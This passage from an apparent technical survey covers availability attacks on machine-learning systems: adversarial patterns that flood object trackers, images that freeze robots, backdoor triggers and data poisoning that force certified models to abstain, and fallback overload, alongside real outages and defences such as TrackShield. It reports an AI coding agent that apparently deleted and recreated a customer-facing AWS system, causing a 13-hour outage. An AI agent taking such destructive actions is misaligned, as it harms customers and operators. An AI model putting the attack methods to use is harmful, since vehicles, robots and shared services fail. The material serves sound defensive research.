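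The EVADE results suggest that the early NMS attacks are impractical against an unknown car with a fast GPU. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on tracking, which EVADE didn't test and where nearly all of SlowPerception's delay occurred.

### TrackFlood and detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, don't need NMS because they are trained to produce one box per object. They also evaluate a fixed number of possible boxes in every frame, 8,400 in the YOLO models and 300 in RT-DETR, so extra objects in the picture don't slow them down.

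The tracker still has to match whatever objects the detectors report. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked the tracker in *TrackFlood* by adding a fixed pattern to recorded driving scenes, with a separate pattern for each detector. They timed everything on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots, with the detector running on its GPU and the tracker on its CPU.

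The strength of a pattern is the most it can change any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers treated a change of up to 8 as too small for people to notice and used 32 as a stress test. The table shows results for YOLOv10 with a deadline of 33 milliseconds:

| Tracker | Slowdown at strength 8 | Deadlines missed | Slowdown at strength 32 | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
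| ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| DeepOCSORT | 2.12× | 0% | 13.15× | 100% |
| BoT-SORT with correction for camera movement | 1.14× | 12% | 3.30× | 100% |

The detector's own running time changed by at most about 1%, so someone who tested only the detector would conclude that the attack had failed.

BoT-SORT was the only one of these trackers to miss deadlines under the weaker pattern, although it slowed down the least. Its correction for camera movement takes a long time whatever the picture shows, which leaves little time to spare before each deadline. At half the weaker strength, it was only 1% slower than normal and still missed 7% of its deadlines, so the attack probably didn't cause most of those misses.

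The stronger pattern didn't make every combination of detector and tracker miss the deadline. With YOLO26 and ByteTrack, the total time roughly tripled, but no frame was late because the pair normally finishes well before the deadline. With RT-DETR and ByteTrack, the total time nearly doubled, and 26% of frames missed the deadline because RT-DETR is slower and leaves the tracker less time.

Crowded scenes made the attack more effective. With every detector, the tracker slowed down most in the busiest of the four test recordings. A car may therefore be easier to delay in heavy traffic, when its software already has the most objects to follow.

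The researchers altered the frames digitally and had full knowledge of the detector. They haven't shown that a projector or a sticker could produce the same effect. Many of the phantom detections were of things that rarely appear on a road, such as the chairs, umbrellas and dining table reported in one scene. A car that ignored such objects before tracking would avoid part of the extra work.

### Machines that stop without slowing down

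Phantom objects can also stop a car directly. If the tracker reports many obstacles ahead, the planning software may brake long before a delay could cause a crash. Ma and colleagues wanted the simulated car to crash, so they designed SlowPerception to keep most phantoms out of the tracker's reports, which include an object only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames. In one digital test, the tracker held about 2,400 tracks on average but reported only about 4. An attacker who only wanted to block a road would not need to hide the phantoms.

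FreezeVLA, the altered image that freezes a robot, has the same result without adding computation. Suppose the robot's model has to send a movement command every 100 milliseconds and takes 60 milliseconds to calculate each one. Under attack, it still takes 60 milliseconds, but every command is to stay still. The robot does no work, even though each command is ready 40 milliseconds before its deadline and the amplification factor is 1.

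A timer on the model can't detect that a robot has frozen, so the operator has to check whether the robot is making progress. But a robot may stand still for good reasons, such as waiting for someone to pass. If ordinary waits last up to 20 seconds, an alarm after 60 seconds would cause few false alerts, but a frozen robot could go unnoticed for a minute. That may not matter in a warehouse aisle, but it could matter a great deal if the robot is helping a patient out of bed.

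The false spoken warnings described earlier are harder to deal with. An operator can't have a robot ignore people who tell it to stop, because some of them will have seen a real danger.

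## When a delayed component stops the whole system

In the SlowTrack tests, tracking slowed down about 16 times as much as the whole perception pipeline. The pipeline's delay is the one that matters, because a car reacts only to the finished result. In their survey, Gu and colleagues name six conditions that decide whether a slow component makes a system fail:

- its share of the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the total time
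- the headroom, meaning how far an attack can slow it compared with how much delay the system can absorb
- existing caps and timeouts
- accumulation of work over time
- sharing of resources with other users
- the consequence of a late result

None of these depends on the model alone. Two of them, the share and the headroom, can be combined in a short formula.

### How much one stage can slow down

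Suppose a pipeline normally takes time *T*, and one stage accounts for a share *f* of it. That stage takes fT, and everything else takes (1 − f)T. If the stage slows down by a factor *A*, the new total is

(1 − f)T + A·f·T = T × [1 + f(A − 1)]

The pipeline as a whole therefore slows down by a factor of 1 + f(A − 1). It misses a deadline *D* only if the new total is greater than *D*, which happens when

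A > 1 + (D/T − 1) ÷ f

Take a pipeline that normally needs 25 milliseconds, of which tracking uses 2.5, so that *f* is 0.1. If the deadline is 50 milliseconds, D/T is 2 and tracking must slow down more than 11-fold before a result is late. If the deadline is 30 milliseconds, D/T is 1.2 and anything over a threefold slowdown is too much. The table gives the threshold for other cases:

| Stage's share of normal time | Deadline 5% above normal time | Deadline 20% above | Deadline twice normal time |
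|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2× | 5× | 21× |
| 10% | 1.5× | 3× | 11× |
| 50% | 1.1× | 1.4× | 3× |

A system that runs close to its deadline can miss it even if an attack slows the system only slightly. A small relative slowdown can also be a long delay if the system was already slow. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that BoT-SORT had the highest 99th-percentile latency in the TrackFlood tests, although its relative slowdown looked small because its correction for camera movement was already time-consuming.

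The formula also gives a rough check on published results. SlowTrack's average factors, 453.8 for tracking and 28.4 for the pipeline, are consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the pipeline's time.

The calculation assumes that the stages run one after another and that nothing else changes. Many vehicles run some stages in parallel, and the formula can then overestimate the harm. For example, if camera processing takes 40 milliseconds, laser processing takes 60 and the planner waits for both, the camera stage can take 1.5 times as long without delaying the planner. The formula underestimates the harm if an attack slows several stages at once, as phantom objects do when they add work for both the duplicate filter and the tracker.

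The share *f* isn't always fixed either. Some systems send an input through different models depending on what the earlier ones find, so an attacker can aim for the route that requires the most computation. According to the survey, an attack called AESOP increased the number of arithmetic operations 2,407-fold this way, compared with 117-fold when it targeted only the single most vulnerable model.

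### Ceilings and timeouts

Every attack is limited in how much it can slow a stage. For example, a detector can propose only a limited number of boxes, and a language model stops at its output limit. If the maximum slowdown is below the threshold in the formula, no attack on that stage alone can make the system miss its deadline.

The output limit is often set without much thought. One study cited in the survey found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. If a sentence normally takes 25 tokens to translate, a limit of 500 lets an attacker make the model write up to 20 times as much. A limit of 100 would reduce this to 4 times as much, but it would also cut off some long, genuine translations.

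When an attack reaches a cap or timeout, it can cause incomplete results instead of late ones. Suppose a car's software cancels tracking after 20 milliseconds. The planner always gets its data on time, but under attack the data may not include the speed of the pedestrian ahead. An engineer who checks only for late results would miss this failure.

AESOP tested such limits by processing inputs in batches, limiting the queue and changing the confidence thresholds. Under attack, the system either processed far fewer inputs or discarded 96.7% of its data. The limits kept the queue from growing forever, but for a security camera or a car, losing nearly all the data could be as bad as getting it late.

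### When delays accumulate

A short delay can outlast its cause if a system has to finish old work before starting new work. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds and the software normally needs 21 milliseconds to process it. An attack or a crowded junction raises the processing time to 40 milliseconds. Each frame then adds 7 milliseconds to the backlog, and after 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, the software is 700 milliseconds behind.

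When the processing time returns to normal, the software gains back only 12 milliseconds per frame, so it needs another 58 frames, almost two seconds, to catch up. Until then, its results describe where things were a moment ago, even though each frame is easy to process. Software that drops old frames avoids the backlog but loses information.

SlowTrack's phantom tracks build up much as data fills the key-value cache on a language-model server. For systems with this kind of buildup, Gu and colleagues recommend measuring the backlog and recovery time as well as each request's delay.

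### Sharing a server that is nearly full

In a shared service, the person who waits is often not the one who sent the expensive request. The simplest model of a queue shows why this can get bad quickly. It has a single server that can handle μ requests a second on average, and λ requests arrive each second. If requests arrive independently of each other and their processing times vary randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution), the average wait before processing starts is

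ρ ÷ [μ(1 − ρ)], where ρ = λ/μ

Adding the average processing time, 1/μ, gives a mean response time of

1 ÷ (μ − λ)

or one divided by the unused capacity. In this model, the 99th-percentile response time (P99) is about 4.6 times the mean. For a server that can handle 100 requests a second:

| Requests per second | Mean response time | P99 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 ms | 0.23 s |
| 95 | 200 ms | 0.92 s |
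| 99 | 1 s | 4.6 s |

At a load of 80 requests a second, four more raise the mean response time only from 50 to about 63 milliseconds, but at 95 they raise it from 200 milliseconds to one second.

An attacker can have the same effect without sending more requests. Suppose 2 of the 80 requests each second take ten times as long as normal. The server then has as much work as 98 ordinary requests per second would bring, and the formula gives a mean response time of 500 milliseconds. The actual mean would be higher, because a few very long requests delay every request behind them. A calculation that accounts for this gives about 1.4 seconds, 28 times the original response time.

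Real servers have limited queues and refuse requests when those queues are full. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) simulated a queue with room for 64 requests, using processing times measured on a real GPU. The server could handle about 36.5 images a second and normally received 23. When half of the clients sent altered images, the load rose by about 60% and reached the server's capacity. P99 latency for harmless requests rose from between 0.13 and 0.76 seconds, depending on how evenly the requests arrived, to about 1.7 seconds. On a server with twice the capacity, the same attack would have raised the load to only half of capacity.

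A server can fill up for reasons other than the number of requests. In the Fill and Squeeze experiments, making the model write longer answers did less harm than putting pressure directly on the scheduler and the cache. An operator who limits only the length of answers may therefore remain vulnerable to the more damaging method.

### Sending everything to the backup

The effect of a late or missing result depends mostly on the fallback. For instance, a tracker can keep following an object for a few frames after the detector misses it. Earlier research cited in the survey found that an attack on a detector may need a success rate of over 98% to change the tracker's output. But a fallback also has limited capacity, and an attacker can deliberately overload it.

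*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023) demonstrates a way to trigger a fallback on demand. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input, such as a slight change to each pixel, could have altered a model's prediction. If the proof succeeds, the system uses the prediction. Otherwise, the model abstains and the system passes the case to its fallback, which may be a person or a simpler program.

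Some abstentions are normal. An exact proof takes too long for all but small networks, so practical certifiers use approximations and sometimes fail to prove things that are true.

The attacker can make the system abstain at will by using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only if the input contains a certain trigger. In these experiments, the trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image. An attacker who supplies the finished model can train it so that proofs fail on images with the trigger and succeed on all others. An attacker who can only contribute training data adds images that have the trigger and random labels. The model can't learn a consistent answer for these images, so its scores for the different answers end up close together, and the proof fails because the certifier needs a clear gap between them.

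An earlier version of the paper, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021), gives detailed results. These are some of them, with the share of predictions that the certifier could prove robust:

| Task and attack | Ordinary images, attacked model | Images with trigger, clean model | Images with trigger, attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1% poisoned data | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
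| Handwritten digits, attacker trains the model | 94.1% | 94.8% | 0% |
| Road signs, 1% poisoned data | 82.2% | 83.0% | 40.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 1% poisoned data, training for provable robustness | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |

The training method and the amount of change allowed per pixel differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the attacks. The attacked models behave almost normally on ordinary images, so a customer would probably miss the backdoor.

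In the experiment where the share fell to zero, the attacker also trained the model to answer correctly. The model classified nearly 99% of the images with the trigger correctly, but the system would have discarded all of those answers. The 2023 version of the paper also reports that the trigger can make a model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs.

The last row may be the most worrying result, although it looks like a failed attack. The attack damaged the model's integrity instead of its availability. Models trained that way correctly classified only about 9% of images with the trigger, on average. The certifier was proving that small changes wouldn't alter the answer, not that the answer was correct.

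The exact figures are uncertain, since the setting in the first row left 15.6% of predictions certified in the main experiment but only 3.5% in another. The networks were also small. On a larger network for road signs, the certifier could prove only 20% of predictions robust on ordinary images and 10% on images with the trigger. A carmaker would be unlikely to use a sign reader that abstained on 80% of ordinary images, so the attack isn't an immediate threat to cars on the road.

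Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. Two failed to detect the backdoor because they look for triggers that push a model towards one particular wrong answer. The third, removing inactive parts of the network, helped somewhat, raising the certified share from 15.6% to 38%.

Protecting the training process would solve only part of the problem. Leino et al. (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, showed that small changes to an input can force a certified network to reject it even though the network would have classified it correctly. The attack needs no backdoor because the defence itself rejects any input that fails the robustness check, including many that no attacker could cause the network to misclassify.

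### How a backup runs out of capacity

Forced abstention becomes an outage when the fallback costs more than the model. If the model abstains in a share *a* of cases, the average cost per case is

cost of model + a × cost of fallback

The model has to run before it can abstain, so every decision includes the model's running time. If the model takes 5 milliseconds and the person who handles abstentions takes 5 seconds, the average decision takes 105 milliseconds at an abstention rate of 2% and about 2.5 seconds at a rate of 50%.

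One of Lorenz and colleagues' examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Suppose it receives 10,000 apps a day and the model abstains on 2% of them. The reviewers get 200 apps a day and can check 300. An attacker then hides a trigger in a software library that a tenth of all apps use. The model abstains on those 1,000 apps and on 2% of the other 9,000, so the reviewers get 1,180 a day and their backlog grows by 880 each day.

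After a week, 6,160 apps are waiting. Even if the store then removes the trigger from every new submission, the reviewers can spare only 100 checks a day, so they need about two months to clear the backlog. A security update for a banking app could be stuck in it. The store could let apps through without a review, but then it might publish malware.

A fault can overload people in the same way. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis sent the company's remote staff so many requests that a backlog built up.

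Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. This is good advice for a fallback that runs on a computer, but often unrealistic for one that relies on people. An app store with enough reviewers to check every submission would have little reason to use a model. Lorenz and colleagues also suggest guaranteeing a maximum rate at which anyone can force a system to abstain, which would let an operator plan staffing. However, their experiments show that current certifiers are far from offering such a guarantee.

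A fallback that needs less work than the normal method is much harder to overload. For example, a car can slow down, and a scheduler can return to a fixed rule that reserves the full amount a customer requested. These fallbacks lower quality, and a datacenter may run out of room for new customers if every host reserves the full amount.

### Systems that can stop and systems that can't

The simplest fallback is to do nothing. For example, a login system that can't recognise a face can refuse access, and a warehouse robot can stand still.

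A moving car can't stop instantly when its perception software fails. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 10 seconds and 100 metres to stop. During that time it has to stay in its lane and detect anything in front of it, which requires the software that has just failed. Braking hard shortens the stop to 2.5 seconds and 25 metres, but increases the risk that the car behind will run into it. A car that relies on stopping therefore needs a second perception system, even a crude one, that doesn't share a processor or a queue with the first.

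The harm also depends on how many vehicles stop. One car stopped at the roadside is a nuisance, but if a sticker on a road sign stops every car that passes, or a fault stops a whole fleet at once, the stopped cars can block a street that an ambulance needs.

An aircraft can't stop in flight, so the fallback has to keep doing the job, perhaps less well, until the aircraft has landed. Antilock braking is an easier case because the ordinary brakes still work if the antilock computer fails.

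Some datacenter systems can tolerate longer delays than others. If a scheduler stops placing VMs for a minute, the VMs already running aren't affected. If the pause lasts an hour, some services will start to break, because autoscalers can't add servers and customers can't replace VMs that have failed. A delay causes problems sooner in the software that manages memory on an oversubscribed host. Customers' programs keep requesting memory while that software is stopped, and if the host has little to spare, the programs may slow down or crash within minutes.

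## Outages that happened without an attacker

When a system that relies on predictions fails without an attacker, engineers have to work out whether a prediction was wrong or something around the model broke. A simple test is whether a perfectly accurate model would have prevented the outage. If not, retraining the model won't fix the problem, because the cause lies in the surrounding system, which prepares the model's inputs, loads the model, delivers its predictions and takes over when there are none.

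### Cloudflare's oversized feature file

Cloudflare's network delivers pages from many websites to their visitors and filters out malicious traffic. On 18 November 2025, much of the traffic through the network ended in error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

Each request that Cloudflare handles passes through a proxy program, where a machine-learning model scores how likely the request is to come from a bot. Customers can use the score to block bots. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to calculate the score. A database query produces a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

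The failure developed in four steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of a second set of tables, which held the underlying data.
2. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which set it wanted. It now returned columns from both, which filled the file with duplicates.
3. To save time, the proxy reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200.
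4. The code that checked the limit didn't handle the resulting error, so the proxy crashed and visitors saw an error page.

The account isn't entirely consistent, because it describes the file as doubling in size, and twice 60 is only 120. But an outside monitoring company, ThousandEyes (2025), also recorded server errors from about 11:30 and traced them to the bot-detection feature.

Some customers still used an older version of the proxy, which kept running with the same file but gave every request a score of zero. Sites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. The fault that caused a loss of availability in the new version therefore caused a loss of integrity in the old one.

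Engineers took a long time to find the cause. The permissions change reached the database machines gradually, so each new file could be either good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and the team suspected a flooding attack. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers didn't start working to restore an old feature file until 13:37. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide six minutes later.

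During the outage, debugging software used so much processor time recording the errors that it slowed other responses. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer control panel until about 15:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

The proxy crashed before the model could score any requests, so even a perfect bot detector would not have prevented the outage. Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, add more switches to turn off a feature across the network, and stop error reports from using up resources.

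### Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. The power failed at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), and around 21,000 customers were still without it the next morning. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets after the traffic lights went out. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

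Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. That Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights. The requests came in faster than the company could answer them, and some cars waited in traffic for a reply.

Waymo had set up these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The December outage put much of a larger fleet in the same situation at once, like virtual machines that all get busy together on an oversubscribed host. If one in twenty of those 7,000 crossings had led to a request, the staff would have had 350 to answer. The company doesn't say how many requests there were, how long cars waited or how many got stuck. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the dark traffic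 lights.

A perfect model would have helped here, because a car that could always tell when it was safe to cross wouldn't need to ask. But the successful crossings suggest that the cars usually could tell, and that the larger problem was a rule about asking for help that suited a small fleet.

As the power cut continued, city officials asked residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused the service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups. It has since begun sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively, and has promised better emergency planning and further training for emergency crews. Fewer requests to staff will shorten the queue but also mean fewer human checks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often staff used to stop a car from making a mistake, which Waymo doesn't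 report.

### A hundred stopped taxis in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). Some of the cars were on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The police reported no injuries.

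Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so most of the fleet may have kept running. At least one passenger had trouble reaching help and said that the system cut him off each time he pressed the car's emergency button. He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

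The cause is uncertain. Police blamed a "system failure", and Baidu didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed network problems, while 凤凰网科技 describes a cloud system fault. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a communication fault or a software flaw may have triggered the cars' "safe stop".

None of these accounts has enough technical detail to show whether the cars stopped because they lost their connection or because the driving model was flawed. If they lost their connection, their perception models may have been working properly. Each car would have followed its fallback correctly, and the designers would have overlooked what happens when a hundred cars do this at once. If the driving model was at fault, better predictions might have kept the cars from stopping.

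After one evening's failure, China suspended new licences for cars that drive without human supervision, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Authorisations were in force again by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). In early August, Apollo Go was again taking passengers in three districts of Wuhan, after a break of about four months.

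### An AI agent at Amazon

In 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary, a coding agent called Kiro decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, which took it offline for 13 hours in December 2025.

Amazon disputes this explanation. It blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

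Both explanations can be true, because an agent can make a bad decision that loose permissions let it carry out. Amazon told Reuters that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence", which implies that they were involved. A better agent might have left the system alone, and tighter permissions would have stopped a bad agent or a careless engineer. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems, which makes sense under either explanation.

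The companies also disagree about a second incident. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that it didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon's later blog post calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident was confined to internal systems. Without a published record of the agent's instructions and actions, outsiders can't tell how much the December interruption depended on the agent's own decisions.

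### Faults that mislead an autoscaler

A controller can also make a bad decision because a fault distorts the measurements it relies on. *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities* tested this with six virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, all running the same simulated social network with five users. Three of them went through a five-minute disturbance, and the other three served for comparison.

The study then calculated what an autoscaler would do with each group's measurements. The rule for adding or removing copies of a service was

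copies needed = current copies × highest recent use ÷ target use

rounded up. Suppose three copies peak at 45% processor use and the target is 50%. The rule gives 2.7, so the service keeps three copies. If a stalled disk pushes the reading to 100%, the rule gives six, although no more users have arrived.

The table shows some of the errors for this rule and for one that changes the size of each machine. The target is 85% use unless noted.

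| Disturbance | Effect on processor use | Error in number of copies | Error in machine size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk stops responding | Rises to nearly 100% | 67% too many | Over 140% too large |
| Flood of web requests | Rises and stays high | 50% too many | Over 140% too large |
| Half of the data packets to the database are lost | Rises because of retries and logging | 33% too many (target 50%) | 69% too large |
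| Network delay of 200 milliseconds | Falls while programs wait | Too few | 17% too small |

The network delay is the most worrying for availability because the autoscaler removes capacity when users are already getting slow responses. This result may partly be chance, though, because a five-minute dip should lower the highest reading in the study's 15-minute window only if the peak would otherwise have come during those five minutes.

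Another reason to doubt the machine-size figures is that the formula, as printed, would halve the size of a machine running exactly at a 50% target, leaving it fully loaded.

The study estimates that a disk fault can add up to $258 a month in costs if the autoscaler mistakenly adds copies. This seems to assume the extra copies run all month. One of the larger machines tested costs $0.344 an hour, which comes to about $251 for a month but only about 9 cents for 15 minutes.

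These are also severe disturbances. The study used attack strengths selected because they were more likely than not to mislead the autoscaler, and an extreme software fault because libraries often hide minor ones. The autoscaler follows a fixed rule, but a learned one given the same readings could make similar mistakes. The study recommends checking a second measurement, such as disk activity or network delay, before acting.

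### AWS's outage without a learned model

False readings contributed to a much larger failure at AWS on 19 and 20 October 2025. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes conventional automation and mentions no learned model.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One AWS program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use, and three copies of another program put the plans into effect. Late on 19 October, two of these copies interfered with each other:

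1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The second copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers repaired it manually. They finished at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began, but the wider disruption continued until 2:20 p.m.

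Much of the remaining time went into clearing backlogs. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them because it depends on DynamoDB. Running virtual machines kept working, but customers couldn't start new ones. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed to reconnect that their attempts timed out before the program could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers began limiting new work and restarting the program at 4:14 a.m., and the program had recovered by 5:28.

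Next, network connections for new virtual machines were delayed. An automatic health check tested some machines before their connections were ready and wrongly marked working equipment as failed. It then removed that equipment from service, which left some applications short of capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off part of this automation and returned the working equipment to service.

Another safeguard failed because it only covered cases where a system did not respond. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. AWS had also designed the site to bypass the system that supplies account information if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the account system instead returned invalid information, which caused the site to lock out legitimate customers.

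AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove, test recovery of the server-management program, and slow incoming work based on queue length. A provider could need all these changes whether a learned model or a fixed rule makes the decisions.

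## Limits, monitors and fallbacks that keep a system available

Each change AWS planned after its October 2025 outage limits one quantity, such as the capacity a failed health check can remove, and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Defences for prediction systems work the same way, so an operator needs to know what each one limits.

### Caps before and after the expensive step

In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work that enters a stage, from emission caps, which limit the results that leave it. The difference matters for non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes from a detector's output.

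Ultralytics, whose software runs many YOLO detectors, limits detections to 300 per image by default. The EVADE tests lowered this limit to 10 and ran four attacks that create phantom objects. The number of boxes left after non-maximum suppression fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 or 6 in an unaltered image.

The software applies this limit only after NMS has finished, so the limit does not reduce the work NMS does. If 10,000 boxes barely overlap, NMS still makes about 50 million comparisons before the software discards all but 10 boxes. Capping the input to NMS at the 1,000 most confident boxes would reduce this to about 500,000 comparisons, though sorting the boxes would also take time. Gu and colleagues found no study that measures how such a cap changes NMS time under attack.

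The emission cap helps the tracker by limiting it to 10 detections per frame. But false tracks can still build up from frame to frame, and SlowTrack works even with a limit of 500 detections. The cap of 10 was chosen to match the largest number of objects in the individual photographs used. At a busy junction, it would discard real cars and pedestrians.

Capping the length of a language model's answer, at 500 tokens for example, also caps the computation needed to write it, because each token takes one pass through the model. It doesn't cap the computation needed to read the prompt. Asking the model to be brief isn't a cap, because the model may write more anyway and an attacker can remove the instruction.

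A timer directly limits how long a step can run. For example, Ultralytics' software can skip the rest of a batch of images when non-maximum suppression (NMS) takes too long, but the skipped images then have no results.

### TrackShield

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts admission caps inside the tracker, where SlowTrack's phantom tracks accumulate. It protects ByteTrack, which matches detections to tracks in three rounds. The first round uses confident detections, the second uses less confident ones, and the third handles tentative tracks.

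TrackShield limits how many tracks and detections enter each round. The limits come from ordinary video and are just above the 99th percentile of the numbers seen there. In the main test, they allowed at most

24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

possible pairs per frame. Without them, the attack's average of about 1,678 tracks and the detector's maximum of 500 detections could produce more than 800,000 pairs.

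These caps always apply. A monitor also looks for unusual changes, such as a sudden rise in the number of tracks. When it finds one, TrackShield allows at most 15 new tracks per frame. If at least three of the last five frames look abnormal, TrackShield also deletes any track that meets two of three conditions: it is very new, it has few matches, or its confidence is low. The monitor relies on counts because an overheated processor or another program can also cause a slowdown.

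The researchers tested TrackShield on a Jetson AGX Orin with a deadline of 50 milliseconds, since the software needed more than 33 even without an attack:

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, monitor's responses only | 365.0 | 44.18 ms | 100% |
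| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps removed most of the delay, but the software still missed most deadlines until TrackShield also deleted tracks.

While the deletion rule is active, TrackShield deletes all new tracks, including those of real objects, because every track is recent and has few matches at first. In a separate accuracy test with 12,075 labelled objects, counted frame by frame, the tracker missed 8,263 under attack without TrackShield and 12,047 with it. The planning software would receive its list of objects on time, but the list would be almost empty. If the software then treated the road as clear, the result could be more dangerous than a late list.

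Gu and colleagues argue that prompt output, even if poor, gives other software a chance to detect the problem and start a fallback. The car then needs a signal that the list is unreliable. TrackShield's caps could provide one, because in the accuracy test at least one cap took effect on every attacked frame but on only 11% of ordinary frames. For example, a car might start its fallback when the caps have been active for 30 frames in a row, but the paper includes no test of such a rule.

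On ordinary video, TrackShield caused the tracker to miss 147 more objects and lowered a standard accuracy score from 57.6 to 56.5. At the monitor's most sensitive setting, the score fell to 17.4. TrackShield can also reduce the number of tracks too much when an attack is ineffective. In one recording, the attack raised the average number of tracks only from 41.5 to 50.2, but TrackShield reduced it to 4.

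The caps protect only the matching step. Some trackers first run a neural network on each detection to recognise objects by their appearance. In a test with such a tracker, TrackShield reduced the tracking time under attack from 26.65 seconds per frame to 10.94. The appearance network took about 10.85 of those seconds because it ran before the caps applied.

### A cap in front of the tracker

The defence in Gu and colleagues' *TrackFlood* paper acts earlier, between the detector and the tracker. It passes on only the most confident detections in each frame, up to a fixed number, so it also limits the work of an appearance network. These are some of the results with the weaker attack pattern and the ByteTrack tracker:

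| Detector | Maximum detections per frame | Ordinary detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | No limit | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | No limit | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

With RT-DETR, the strictest of these limits discards 58% of ordinary detections to avoid a slowdown of about 7%. The weaker attack caused no missed deadlines with ByteTrack, so a car would be better off without the limit in that case. A limit could be worthwhile against the stronger attack, which did cause missed deadlines, but the defence tests didn't include that attack.

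The tests also count detections without checking whether they are correct. An attacker who knew the cap could try to give phantom objects higher confidence scores than real ones, so that phantoms fill every place under the cap. Because false tracks can still build up over time, the researchers suggest combining this cap with limits inside the tracker.

### Sharing a cloud model between devices

In the GateDrain attack, altered images make devices send more work to a shared cloud model. Gu and colleagues propose a defence, Bounded Escalation, that rations this work without trying to recognise altered images.

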